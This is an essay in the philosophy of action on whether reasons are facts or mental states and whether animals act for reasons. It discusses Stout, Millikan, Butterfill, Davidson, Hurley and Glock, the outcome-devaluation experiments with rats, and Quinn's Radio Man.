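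Stout developed this approach in his doctoral thesis, *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991). In one of his examples, Boris returns a jacket because he cannot afford it. Many philosophers would say that the real explanation is that Boris *thinks* he cannot afford it. Stout calls this move the *internalist shift*. He thinks that beliefs can explain actions, but only because a more basic explanation, in terms of the facts, is available for actions in general.

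In his thesis, he also denies that evolution gives things purposes in the sense that actions have them. He imagines the police arranging an identity parade to find a mugger about six feet tall. Their procedure explains why everyone in the parade is about that height, but not how one of the men, Robert Jones, came to be six feet tall, which depends on his genes and diet. Similarly, selection explains why a population of moths on polluted trees is black, since birds ate the paler ones. But a particular moth turns black because of its genes, and would do so even if all the trees had turned white.

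Stout thinks that a purpose also requires the process that produces an activity to be sensitive to whether *that very activity* will serve the end, even when the future will not be like the past. He therefore does not attribute purposes of this sort to pancreases or incubating seagulls. The male hoverfly would presumably not qualify either, because his turn depends on the image on his retina and is the same whether the image comes from a female or a bird. Millikan and Stout are both Teleologists, but they disagree about whether the fly's function is already a purpose.

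Someone who explains actions by facts needs to account for people who get the facts wrong. In *Internalising Practical Reasons* (2004), Stout discusses a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes because he believes that 90 have passed. The rule he should follow is to blow the whistle when 90 minutes have been played (ignoring injury time), not when he *believes* they have, because by that second rule he would not have made a mistake. Stout suggests that to believe that 90 minutes have passed is to work on the assumption that they have. The belief describes how the referee's process of acting works, and is not a further item in that process.

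Stout complains that philosophers who confine reason to the mind divide action into two stages. First, facts about the world lead a person to form beliefs and intentions, and reasons are supposed to guide him in doing so. Then those beliefs and intentions cause his body to move, but reasons no longer guide what happens, so their guidance ends before he has done anything.

The psychologist Rachlin, reviewing the 1996 book in *Philosophical behaviorism*, welcomed it because it does not treat beliefs and desires as unobservable events inside an organism. But the referee's mistake does not show that the Mentalist is wrong. She can agree that the relevant consideration is the time played, not the referee's belief about it, and still say that his belief makes that consideration his reason.

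### Reasons that belong to no one

Ants remove their dead from the nest, which helps to keep it clean. They respond to a chemical cue and have no idea of death or hygiene. Daniel Dennett would call the benefit of this behaviour a free-floating rationale, like the benefit of the gazelle's leap. We may first attribute the reason to the animal and then learn that the animal is too simple to have it. Dennett thinks that we can then transfer the reason from the individual to the evolving genotype, if it is no coincidence that the behaviour was so sensible. This does not mean that anybody recognised the reason, whether an ant, an ancestor of the ant or Mother Nature.

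If we know that ants respond to the chemical and that clean nests helped earlier colonies to survive, adding that there is a rationale for removing the dead does not help us predict anything. One might therefore object that these rationales are redundant, but the rationale still explains why the behaviour persisted, as it does for the gazelle's leap.

Dennett thinks we find such reasons by interpreting nature as if it were a designer, much as we interpret people by treating them as rational. Both kinds of interpretation leave some freedom. Millikan, by contrast, thinks facts about design come first and interpretations of people have to fit them. Dennett also sees only differences of degree between natural selection and a human engineer, since a dull engineer may adopt the first solution that occurs to him without considering others.

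Even if the difference is one of degree, it matters for explaining what a particular person did. Perhaps the custom of giving flowers has lasted because flowers cheer people up by showing that someone has thought of them. This would help to explain why Ashwin lives in a place with florists. It would also count in favour of his purchase, though he might never have considered it. It would be a free-floating rationale for the purchase, but he would still be buying the lilies because Sarah likes them.

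### Tom overtakes

A Teleologist can accept that people are often aware of their reasons, but according to Butterfill she cannot accept that this awareness makes an action the kind of action it is. On her view, awareness at best lets people detect the standards that already apply to an action because of its function. This might be useful in the long run for monitoring what we do.

Butterfill finds this implausible and compares reasons with targets. If John shoots at a particular rabbit, the basic question is whether he hit that one. We could also ask whether he hit one that was big enough for dinner, had good fur, or came from an overcrowded warren, but these questions are about whether he was aiming at the right rabbit. Similarly, when someone wants his action to be justifiable by certain considerations, those considerations seem to set the basic standard for judging whether it was rational.

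He then gives an example that he thinks the Teleologist cannot explain. Tom is driving Ayesha in his car and wants to impress her. He overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. His action is *akratic*, meaning that he acts against his better judgement.

Butterfill compares Tom with two other drivers. One wants to impress his passenger so badly that he falls into a frenzy and overtakes on impulse, with no purpose. His action is neither rational nor irrational. The other wrongly believes that reckless driving will impress his passenger, so he is misguided but not irrational. Tom differs from the first driver because he overtakes for a purpose, and from the second because he knows that overtaking will not achieve it.

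According to Butterfill, the Teleologist cannot account for Tom's irrational action. On her view, an agent's reasons are normal conditions for the success of his action, so they always favour it. But Tom is irrational only if the reasons relevant to explaining his action include one *against* it, namely that overtaking will not impress Ayesha. That fact could not be a condition for his success. And if there are no conditions under which his action would normally succeed, the Teleologist cannot regard it as purposive at all. The Mentalist can say that Tom fails to act in accordance with what he himself takes to be a reason. Butterfill admits that irrationality is puzzling for the Mentalist too, but thinks it poses no special problem for her theory.

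### Whether Tom is malfunctioning

Butterfill is too quick to infer that an action has no function from the fact that it cannot succeed. On Millikan's theory, a gland can have a function it cannot perform, as Joe's does. Millikan also holds that the function of a desire is to get itself fulfilled, even if this rarely happens. Tom's desire to impress Ayesha still has this function when it leads him to overtake. That seems enough for the Teleologist to say that Tom has a purpose.

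Millikan can also explain what went wrong, because normalizing explanations cover cases where something fails to work properly. Tom knew that bad driving would not impress Ayesha, and this knowledge should have kept him in his lane, but it didn't. The fact that she would be unimpressed is part of the explanation, because it is the condition to which his belief should have adapted his driving.

This also distinguishes the three drivers. The practical thinking of the driver with the false belief may have worked as it should, but on a mistaken assumption. The frenzied driver's desire set off movements without any practical thinking about how to fulfil it. Tom did think about how to fulfil his desire, but his thinking then failed to control what he did. So Butterfill is wrong if he means that no Teleologist can tell these cases apart.

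It is harder for the Teleologist to say what Tom's reason was. If he overtakes because daring displays have often impressed people in the past, then a normal condition for his success is that they impress Ayesha. By the Teleologist's three steps, this would be Tom's reason for overtaking, and by the further step from reasons to beliefs, he would believe it. But he believes the opposite. She would do better to say that Tom acts with a purpose but for no reason, although she would then have to give up the simple idea that the normal conditions for a purposive action are always the agent's reasons.

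Stout would probably question the description of Tom. His thesis discusses people who seem to believe they should not do something but intend to do it. He suggests that such a person may be thinking only of what other people's standards require, or may be mistaken about his own standards. Or the person may have arranged his goals so that he never has to act on the unwelcome thought, in which case he does not really believe it. Perhaps Tom knows that driving instructors disapprove of reckless overtaking but secretly expects Ayesha to find it exciting.

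No doubt this is true of some reckless drivers. But suppose Tom would bet money that Ayesha will be unimpressed, and that he has told his brother not to drive like this when she is in the car. Stout holds that what people believe depends on how they would behave in a range of situations, and in these situations Tom would behave like someone who believes reckless driving does not impress her. Stout also allows that a lapse of attention may make a process fail, so he could say that Tom has the belief but that it fails to guide him on this occasion. This would be close to what Millikan can say.

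Calling Tom's action a malfunction does not show that it is irrational by his own standards. An outboard motor with dirt in its valve also malfunctions, but it is not irrational. The Teleologist can reply that irrationality is a special kind of malfunction, in which a system that is supposed to let beliefs guide actions fails to do so. This describes Tom much better, and it mentions the belief that makes him irrational.

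But a tendency can work properly and still make a person fail by his own standards. Suppose men evolved a tendency to ignore their better judgement in front of women they want to impress, because reckless displays worked often enough for their ancestors. When Tom overtakes, this tendency is working as it should, like the aversion of the rat that refuses harmless corn and starves. Yet by his own standards, Tom is just as irrational as before.

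The Teleologist can still say that Tom's capacity for reasoning has failed to perform its function. But Tom has two mechanisms, and whichever one controls his driving, the other will fail to perform its function. She has to explain why Tom is irrational when he goes against his reasoning but not when he resists the urge to show off. The natural answer is that when he goes against his reasoning, he goes against what he himself regards as a reason. She may add that regarding something as a reason is also a state with a function, and perhaps it is. But even then, the standard by which Tom is irrational applies to him because of what he regards as a reason, which is what the Mentalist claimed.

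### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks that the Mentalist and the Teleologist have each correctly described a different kind of purposive action, so neither kind of explanation covers every case. Some actions are *information-based but unreflective*. The agent has a purpose and there are reasons why the action is a sensible way to achieve it, but he is not led to act by awareness of these reasons. Other actions are *done for reasons*, because the agent's awareness of his reasons as reasons is part of what leads him to act.

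A person can go from one kind of action to the other without changing what she is doing. In another of Butterfill's examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose but not why a kiss should achieve it. The softness of her lips might console him, or the solidarity that a kiss expresses. Once she has worked it out, she carries on kissing him, now partly because she finds it reasonable.

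Butterfill argues that the Mentalist must require this awareness and not only that a person act on a belief, because a belief may cause an action without giving the agent a reason for it. In his example, Richard favours a subordinate because he believes that she is wealthy. Adding that the belief must cause the action "in the right way" only raises the question of what the right way is. Butterfill thinks that if the Mentalist wants the agent's mind to settle the matter, she has to say that the agent sees how what he believes could justify what he does.

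A Mentalist might object that unreflective actions merely look purposive because they are complex. Butterfill replies with a standard account of purposive behaviour, on which the agent has a goal that could lead to any of a range of actions and normally leads to the one best suited to achieving it. This account doesn't require the agent to think about reasons. Experiments with rats give Butterfill some further support, but people also act purposively without reflecting. Someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave may start running without considering whether he hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver notice him and wait.

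The Mentalist could insist that the runner must at least believe that running is a way to catch the bus. Butterfill answers that everyone who acts without thinking about particular reasons would then act for the same reason, "because it works". This would hide the difference between running to reach the bus and running to be seen by the driver. So the first kind of purposive action is a perfectly good way of acting for a purpose, not a sham or defective version of the second. There may be particular reasons why it happens even when the agent has no thoughts about them.

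The case for the second kind is less secure, because it depends heavily on the example of Tom, who overtakes even though what he is aware of counts against it. Butterfill takes Tom's case to show that people's own standards apply to what they do, and he infers that those standards can also control their actions when they are not being irrational. This is plausible, but Tom's case shows only that the standards apply to him, since they do not control what he does. Ayesha's second kiss is a better example of such control, although a Teleologist could say that it has the same function as the first and that the only difference is that Ayesha now understands that function.

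There may also be more than two kinds of purposive action. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can have reasons of its own even if it cannot detach them from a particular context. For example, it might have reasons for acting in its dealings with other animals but be unable to apply the same pattern of reasoning elsewhere. Its reasons must still be connected with one another, and it must be able to make mistakes. If Hurley is right, having reasons of one's own does not require the general conceptual abilities that people have. Butterfill could accept this, because he claims only that there are *at least* two kinds.

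## The rat at the lever: acting for a purpose without thinking about reasons

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. The rat may be pressing in order to get the food. Or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, as a puff of air triggers a blink. The rat presses and eats either way, so we cannot tell which explanation is right just by watching. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to tell the two apart by making the food less appealing to the rat.

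### Spoiling the food

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, one group repeatedly ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group received the pellets and injections at different times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets than the comparison group. Both groups then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others did.

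Psychologists call a test without food an *extinction test*. If the lever had still delivered pellets, the rats might have stopped pressing because it now had a nasty result, which can weaken even a blind habit. According to Shea (2008), habits adjust only after considerable experience of going unrewarded, whereas the system that controls purposive action responds at once to a change in the reward. In the extinction test, pressing had no nasty result. The rats had learned on one occasion that pressing brings pellets and on another that the pellets were bad, and they seem to have pressed less because they could combine the two.

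To test whether illness had merely subdued the rats or made them dislike the chamber, the experimenters gave rats one food for pressing the lever and another for free, then paired one of the foods with illness. Rats pressed less if illness had followed the food they got by pressing than if it had followed the free food.

This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. Psychologists call an act *goal-directed* if it depends on the outcome the animal has learned to expect and on how much the animal values that outcome. They call it a *habit* if the situation triggers it regardless of how much the animal now values the outcome.

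### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect depends on how much training the rats have had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once illness had made them dislike the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pellets and then came to dislike them in the same way pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists take this to show that long practice had turned pressing into a habit, because a rat that was pressing to get the pellets should have pressed less.

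In 1985, Dickinson argued that the amount of practice matters less than what the animal experiences during it. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer finds out that pressing less brings less food. Even limited training can produce a habit if the rate of reward hardly depends on the rate of pressing.

The lecture slides *Training Effects* describe an experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) that supports this explanation. Children aged three and four learned to perform one action to see one video clip and another action to see a different one. Some children always had both actions available, while others had only one at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often, so they had the same amount of practice. The experimenters then showed the children one of the clips until they were tired of it, and afterwards let them choose between the two actions. The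 children who had always had a choice chose the action that showed the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often.

But long training does not always produce a habit (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*). Even after brief training, a rat often presses less once the food is devalued but does not stop. Butterfill, in *Lecture 02*, takes this to mean that a goal-directed process and a habitual one both influence what the rat does. If so, the question of whether a given press is a habit may not always have a yes-or-no answer.

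### The rat that has not tasted the food again

Butterfill's argument that some purposive action is unreflective relies on a different experiment, in which rats continued to press even though training had been brief. Balleine and Dickinson (1991) trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for a sucrose solution. They then made the rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride, some straight after the session and others after a delay, which was too late for the illness to put them off sucrose. Some rats tasted sucrose again before the extinction test. Only rats that had fallen ill straight after the session and had tasted sucrose again pressed less. Without that further taste, the illness made no difference to how much they pressed.

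The experimenters concluded that a rat cannot learn from illness alone that sucrose has become disgusting, but has to taste it again, a process they call *incentive learning*. Suppose a woman eats oysters at a restaurant and is sick that night. A week later she crosses the city to eat them there again, and she doesn't discover that she can't bear oysters until the plate arrives. She had the aversion all week, but it did not affect her plans because she did not know about it.

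Something similar happens with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), rats learned to press for pellets while hungry and then took the test when less hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. This effect depended on the amount of training, but even heavily trained rats showed it when they had more chance to eat the pellets in that state. According to *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), an animal has to learn an outcome's value in a given bodily state by experiencing the outcome, because the state does not directly determine how much the animal values the outcome when acting to get it.

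### Whether Butterfill's inference survives

In Butterfill's simplified version of the experiment, the rat returns to the lever after its illness and presses it as vigorously as a rat that still likes sucrose. When some sucrose arrives, the rat will not go near it and then stops pressing. Butterfill argues that associations cannot explain this, because a rat that associates pressing with sucrose and is averse to sucrose should press very little from the start. He concludes that the rat presses because it still wants sucrose and does not know that it has become averse to it.

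This seems to conflict with the usual reading of Adams's result, which is that rats are acting out of habit when they keep pressing for a spoiled food. But Adams's rats and Butterfill's differ in what they have tasted. In the standard procedure, the experimenters pair the food with illness several times, so from the second pairing onwards the rats taste food that has already made them ill and can learn before the test that they dislike it.

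| Training | Tasted the spoiled food again? | Pressing when no food comes | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Yes | Falls | The rat acts on the food's new value |
| Brief | No | Continues | The rat acts on the food's old value |
| Long | Yes | Continues | The rat acts out of habit |

But the pressing that Butterfill cites could equally be a habit. He considers only associations between pressing and sucrose, whereas a habit is usually thought to link the sight of the lever directly to pressing. Sucrose strengthened this link in the past but is not part of it, so a rat that is now averse to sucrose would press as vigorously as any other. A habit could also explain why the rat stops when sucrose arrives, since an unpleasant result might weaken the link.

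The decisive comparison is with rats that taste sucrose away from the lever. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. The sequence earned water for many sessions, then sucrose for a single half-hour session. During the sucrose session, the rats performed the first action between four and five times a minute on average. All of them then received an injection that made them ill.

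The next day, the experimenters removed the levers and chains. Eight rats received 30 small helpings of sucrose, and the other eight received 30 of water. The day after, the experimenters put the levers and chains back and tested the rats for half an hour without any reward. The rats that had tasted the sucrose again performed the earlier action less often than those that had tasted only water. When the sequence later earned sucrose again, both groups lost interest to a similar extent, so the further taste does not seem to have strengthened the aversion.

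A direct link between lever and pressing cannot easily explain this, because there was no lever to press when the rats tasted the sucrose. The taste affected their pressing because they had learned that pressing leads to sucrose. Since the other rats had the same training, it is reasonable to conclude that their pressing was goal-directed too, though based on an outdated value. So Butterfill's inference holds, but only because of a comparison that is not part of his argument.

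### When a fall in pressing proves too little

In a companion experiment, Balleine and colleagues injected eight rats immediately after the sucrose session and eight others six hours later. In the test the next day, both groups performed the earlier action equally often. However, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less, although they had not tasted sucrose again. The later action was nearer to the reward, which may explain why Rescorla found in 1992 and 1994 that illness could reduce pressing without any further taste of the food. His rats did not have to push open a panel to get the food, so pressing was closer to the reward.

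One explanation is that the rat associates the lever or chain with food, so seeing it excites the rat to act. Illness immediately removes this excitement, which reduces the rat's activity. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated at signals of food, but not in order to get it. There is evidence that damage to one part of a rat's nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, abolishes such excitement but leaves the effects of devaluation intact, while damage to another part does the reverse.

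Hurley gives another reason why a fall in activity after devaluation does not by itself show that an animal was acting for a purpose. Rats approach a place where food normally arrives, and they do so less once they associate the food with nausea. But they still approach when doing so *prevents* the food from arriving. They are sensitive to the food's value, but not to whether approaching gets it. Following Heyes and Dickinson, Hurley holds that an intentional action must be sensitive to both.

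There may be an associative explanation of the further taste. On one account that Balleine and colleagues consider, the earlier action is associated only with less striking features of sucrose. Illness mainly makes the striking features aversive, and the less striking ones become aversive when the rat tastes them together. Psychologists can accept this account and still call the act goal-directed, even if its link to the outcome is an association. The account is a greater problem for Butterfill, who treats control by associations and purposive action as alternatives. He admits that someone might find an associative explanation, but says that his argument does not depend entirely on the rat. A test for purposive action requires little sophistication, so there seems to be a large gap between the most advanced responses to a stimulus and the simplest actions done with awareness of reasons. This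 seems right, but it does not settle whether behaviour in that gap involves a reason of the animal's own.

### What learning adds

Dretske thought that learning could provide one. For example, an animal gets food for a movement only while a light is on, and an inner state comes to cause the movement because that state indicates the light. To explain purposive action, he adds a motivational state, such as hunger. If a hungry rat is rewarded with food for pressing a lever while the light is on, the inner state and the hunger together come to cause the pressing.

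The inner state then plays the part of a belief that the light is on, and the hunger plays the part of a desire for food. Dretske thinks instincts are different. The rat's own experience explains why its inner state causes it to press the lever, but a male hoverfly's genes wired his inner states to his flight muscles before those states had indicated anything to him. They may indicate where a female is, and that may explain why there are flies wired this way, but it doesn't explain why this particular fly is.

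The devaluation experiments suggest that this is not enough for having a reason. A rat that presses the lever out of habit also has a history in which pressing brought food, and a state of the right kind came to control its movements because of what that state indicated. The rat is still hungry, yet it presses for pellets that it will refuse to eat. Dretske could say that it no longer desires these pellets and so is no longer acting for a reason. But if so, the desire cannot simply be hunger, and the history of rewarded pressing cannot be what distinguishes this rat from one that presses in order to eat.

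The rats that pressed less after a further taste of sucrose raise another problem, because no one had punished them for pressing or made pressing less rewarding before the test. If learning had only given an inner state control of the lever, nothing would have weakened that control. The rats must also have kept track of what pressing produced and what that was worth to them. Dretske can allow for this, since each of these states might have acquired its role through learning. But it would then matter how the states combine when the rat acts, and not only how each came about.

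An engineer could build a toy that works in much the same way. It would store a list of what each lever produces and a score for each product, and it would press the lever whose product had the best score. If it changed a score only after a sensor had touched the product, it would keep pressing for a spoiled product until it touched that product again. The toy would pass the devaluation test, but few people would say that it had a reason to press. Dretske would point out that the engineer, not the toy's own experience, determined what its states do. But if the toy learned its list and scores by trial and error, it would be much harder for him to say why the rat has a reason and the toy does not.

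The experiments show which facts would have to be the rat's reasons if it had any. A goal-directed rat's pressing depends on what pressing brings, so "because it brings sucrose" explains why the rat presses now as well as how it came to press. If the rat is acting from habit, the phrase explains only how it came to press. The experiments show more than the thermostat's history does, but we need a further argument to show that the rat is acting in light of the fact that pressing brings sucrose.

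### Davidson on the dog and the oak

Donald Davidson denied that any animal without language could do this. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

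Davidson asks how the dog thinks of the tree. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person might believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to see what would make either belief the right one to attribute to the dog. Davidson also argues that thinking of something as a tree requires many other beliefs, for example that trees grow and that they need soil and water. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but without a good number of them there is no reason to call the thought a thought about a tree.

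He concedes that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than to attribute beliefs and desires to them. But someone might also have no better way to explain the path of a heat-seeking missile than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The usefulness of such an explanation does not show that the missile, or the toy with its list of scores, has any beliefs.

Davidson's main argument has two steps. First, he claims that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief. For example, if he believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he may be surprised, and this requires him to realise that his earlier belief was false. So he must be able to distinguish what he believes from what is true. Second, he claims that this distinction depends on language, because people who talk to each other about the same things can find that one of them is wrong.

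Davidson admits that he cannot prove the second step. He holds that communication is enough to give someone the idea of an objective truth, but he does not know how to show that nothing else could. The first step is doubtful too. When Butterfill's rat presses, gets sucrose and backs away from it, it behaves much as a surprised animal would, and afterwards it acts on what it has found out. Davidson would say that it has merely changed its behaviour. But a creature can correct a mistake without thinking of it *as* a mistake, and Davidson needs to show that a creature which can only do this has no beliefs.

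### Reasons without general concepts

Hurley thinks philosophers reach conclusions like Davidson's because they start with reasons for belief. Someone who believes something for a reason may well need concepts that she can apply to any subject. But Hurley denies that a reason for acting is a reason for *believing* that one should act. If it were, she argues, it would be hard to see how claims about conflicting reasons for action could be true. A person can have a good reason to stay and a good reason to leave, but the beliefs that she should stay and that she should not cannot both be true.

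Hurley also thinks that "having reasons" has a thinner and a richer sense. An agent has reasons in the thinner sense if it has a perspective from which an action is appropriate, and in the richer sense if it can draw general inferences from one subject to another. Someone who argues that animals have no perspective because they cannot draw such inferences confuses the two senses.

An animal must still meet two requirements to act for reasons in the thinner sense. Its perceptions and intentions must combine flexibly, so that it can pursue one end by different means and use one piece of information for different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes, such as choosing a means that does not serve its end. Hurley takes both requirements from Davidson, but unlike him, she thinks a creature can meet them without language and without interpreting anyone else's mind. She also does not require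 the creature to be conscious of its reasons, since people can act for unconscious ones.

One of Hurley's examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee in experiments by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and that dish went to another chimpanzee. To get more sweets, she had to point to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had learned to use, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. With real sweets, she went back to pointing to the larger amount. If Hurley is right, Sheba had a reason to point to the smaller amount, and could act on it, but only when she was dealing with numerals.

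Rats meet some of Hurley's requirements. After brief training, a rat's pressing depends on what it has learned about both the lever and the food. The rat that has not tasted the spoiled food again also makes a kind of mistake. It chooses an effective means, since pressing does bring sucrose, but it is wrong about how much it will like the sucrose. Millikan's rat, which refuses harmless food because it fell ill after eating it, makes a different mistake. But none of the experiments described here shows whether the rat could use its knowledge of the lever for a quite different end, and Hurley's account allows a good deal of variation in how flexible an agent must be.

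The contrast between people, who act on concepts, and animals, which don't, may also be too simple. Shea proposes experiments to study what role concepts play when people make goal-directed decisions. Some of these decisions, such as running for a bus, might use concepts very little.

### Facts as an animal's reasons

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock gives another defence of the view that animals can think. In "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), he rejects Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. He gives more weight to Davidson's other arguments, but thinks they only limit animals to simple thoughts. A dog's behaviour can show that it thinks the cat is up there, but could hardly show that it thinks the cat will come down next Tuesday. The words we use to describe the dog's thought may therefore be more precise than the thought itself.

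In "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009), Glock argues that animals without language can act in light of reasons if we take reasons to be facts rather than states of mind. In Alvarez's example, Mike's reason for selling his car is that he needs cash, not that he believes he needs it. Likewise, the cat's location favours the dog's going to the tree. To act in light of this, the dog has to notice where the cat is and adjust its behaviour, but it does not have to think about its own mind.

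This removes one obstacle, since an animal that cannot think about its beliefs may still respond to facts. But Malcolm's dog is barking up an oak that the cat is not in, so the cat's being there cannot be the fact in light of which the dog acts. Glock can plausibly say that the dog, like Othello, acts on how things seem to it. That again raises the question of what it is for things to seem a certain way to an animal without language, and to answer it Glock has to rely on his defence of simple thoughts.

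Responding to a fact also differs from responding to it as something that favours an act. The rat's pressing depends on the fact that pressing brings sucrose, and it presses less once it has learned that sucrose is disgusting. Someone who requires agents to recognise their reasons *as* reasons will say that the rat doesn't do this. Glock and Hurley can reply that the rat treats the fact as favouring the act, because it presses when it wants what pressing brings and presses less when it doesn't. That description fits the goal-directed rat much better than the habitual rat, which is some evidence that it describes something real. But it also fits the toy that learns its own scores well, so anyone who thinks that the rat has reasons and the toy has none must find a difference beyond the pattern of pressing.

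## The man who turns on radios: whether a drive gives a reason

In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he does not turn radios on "in order to hear anything". The state is only this tendency, whereas a rat that presses a lever for sucrose at least likes sucrose.

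Philosophers call the man in this example Radio Man. Smithies and Weiss's *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* describes him as someone who will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives, so his movements are not twitches. He also doesn't turn the radios on as a means to something else, such as annoying the neighbours.

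Quinn grants that the state may help explain why a particular radio came on. But he cannot see how it gives him any reason to turn one on, even when doing so would not disadvantage him. He writes that the state "does not make the act sensible".

A motive can explain what someone does without justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and wishes to destroy them. His hatred doesn't justify this, but he could tell us what he sees in doing it, whereas Radio Man sees nothing in turning on radios.

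### Desire as a tendency to bring something about

Quinn's example is aimed at the view that desires are dispositions to act, which is the most widely held theory of desire according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest form, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about, where p is a state of affairs such as one's drinking a cup of tea. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many philosophers therefore say that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring p about. Even this definition may count too many dispositions as desires. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and find herself serving that way because she believes it, although she has no desire to double-fault.

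Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave a standard statement of the view. He distinguished beliefs from desires by what happens when a person perceives that p is not the case. A belief that p tends to disappear, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about (quoted in Bromwich 2009, *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*). If Anna sees that the radio is off, she will normally give up any belief that it is on, but if she wants it on, she will normally still want this and reach for the switch. Radio Man's state fits the definition of a desire almost perfectly, since it moves him to act when he sees that a radio is off.

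Smith uses the distinction to argue that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. On his view, to have a motivating reason is to have a goal, a goal is a state that the world must fit, and only desires are such states. Bromwich replies that a belief might also have this role. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false, but until then it might dispose her to be faithful.

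Smith uses "motivating reason" to mean a desire and a belief that together explain an action. Radio Man has one, since he is in a state that fits the definition of a desire and believes that this switch will turn on the radio. Quinn's example is therefore an objection to the further claim that a desire of this sort makes an action rational, not to Smith's theory of how actions are explained. Smith's later paper *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013) describes a "standard story" that comes close to this claim about rationality. According to this story, an action meets the requirements of rationality if the beliefs behind it respect the evidence and the agent's desire for the means coheres with his desire for the end. Radio Man can meet both conditions, since he may be right about which radios are off and how to turn them on.

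This sort of coherence doesn't show that he has any reason to turn radios on. John Broome makes a similar point about belief. If someone irrationally believes that she has a reason to do something, rationality requires her to do it or give up the belief, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to do it. Likewise, Radio Man would be incoherent if he were set on getting the radio to play and refused to touch the switch, but he could restore coherence equally well by losing the drive.

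Smithies and Weiss note that Quinn does not argue for his verdict, and they offer their own argument. If Radio Man thought about what he was doing, he would find that he does not feel like listening to the radio, does not enjoy turning it on and is not helping anyone. He could reasonably conclude that he has no reason to do it. They add the principle that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one.

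This principle would be false of normative reasons in general. If a dam has burst upstream and the radio is about to announce it, there is a reason to turn the radio on, although Radio Man could not discover this by reflection. Smithies and Weiss limit the principle to what is rational given a person's own information, but it may still be too strong. The example also suggests a simpler argument for Quinn's verdict. The danger is a reason for anyone near the radio to turn it on, whether or not he has the drive. If there is no danger and turning it on would bring no other benefit, the drive does not seem to give Radio Man a reason to do so.

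### What would make it a desire

One reply is that Radio Man does not really want the radios to be on. Smith himself suggested in 2011 that Radio Man lacks pleasure, because he would not *like* it if the radios were on. Smithies and Weiss object that people can be attracted to things they would not enjoy. A man may look forward to a retirement that will bore him, and a firefighter may feel that she must save a child although she knows the attempt could kill her. They think Radio Man lacks a feeling of attraction to the *prospect* of turning on radios, or at least a disposition to have this feeling. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, identifies the missing element as pleasure in imagining what one wants. Radio Man can imagine the radio coming on, but the thought does not please him.

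Smithies and Weiss deny that this addition is functional. They rely on an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman feels pain just as we do, but his pain has different causes and effects. Smithies supposes that the madman's hand is burning and that the pain moves him to keep it over the flame. The madman has strong reason to pull his hand away, although he has no tendency to do so. If this is possible, his reason comes from how the pain feels, not from what it makes him do.

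Many functionalists would reply that pleasure and pain are themselves states with a certain role in the mind. But it is hard to see how adding another role would give Radio Man a reason to turn on radios. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for instance, thinks that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a kind of unconscious, reward-based learning. We could add this to the example, so that whenever Radio Man gets a radio to come on, he becomes more likely to repeat what he did. He would then get better at turning on radios, but would have no more reason to do so. If pleasure gives a person a reason to act, its effect on learning does not seem to explain why.

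It is also unclear how feeling attracted to an act gives someone a reason to do it. Smithies and Weiss compare the feeling with perception. When Anna seems to see a cup in front of her, she has a reason to believe one is there, without needing a further reason to trust her eyes. Likewise, feeling attracted to something gives her a reason to believe it has some value, and so a reason to pursue it. But if she knows the cup is an optical illusion, her experience no longer gives her much reason to believe it is there. Similarly, if Radio Man felt attracted to turning on radios but knew it was pointless, the feeling might give him no reason to do it. The comparison supports Smithies and Weiss best when a person has no such knowledge.

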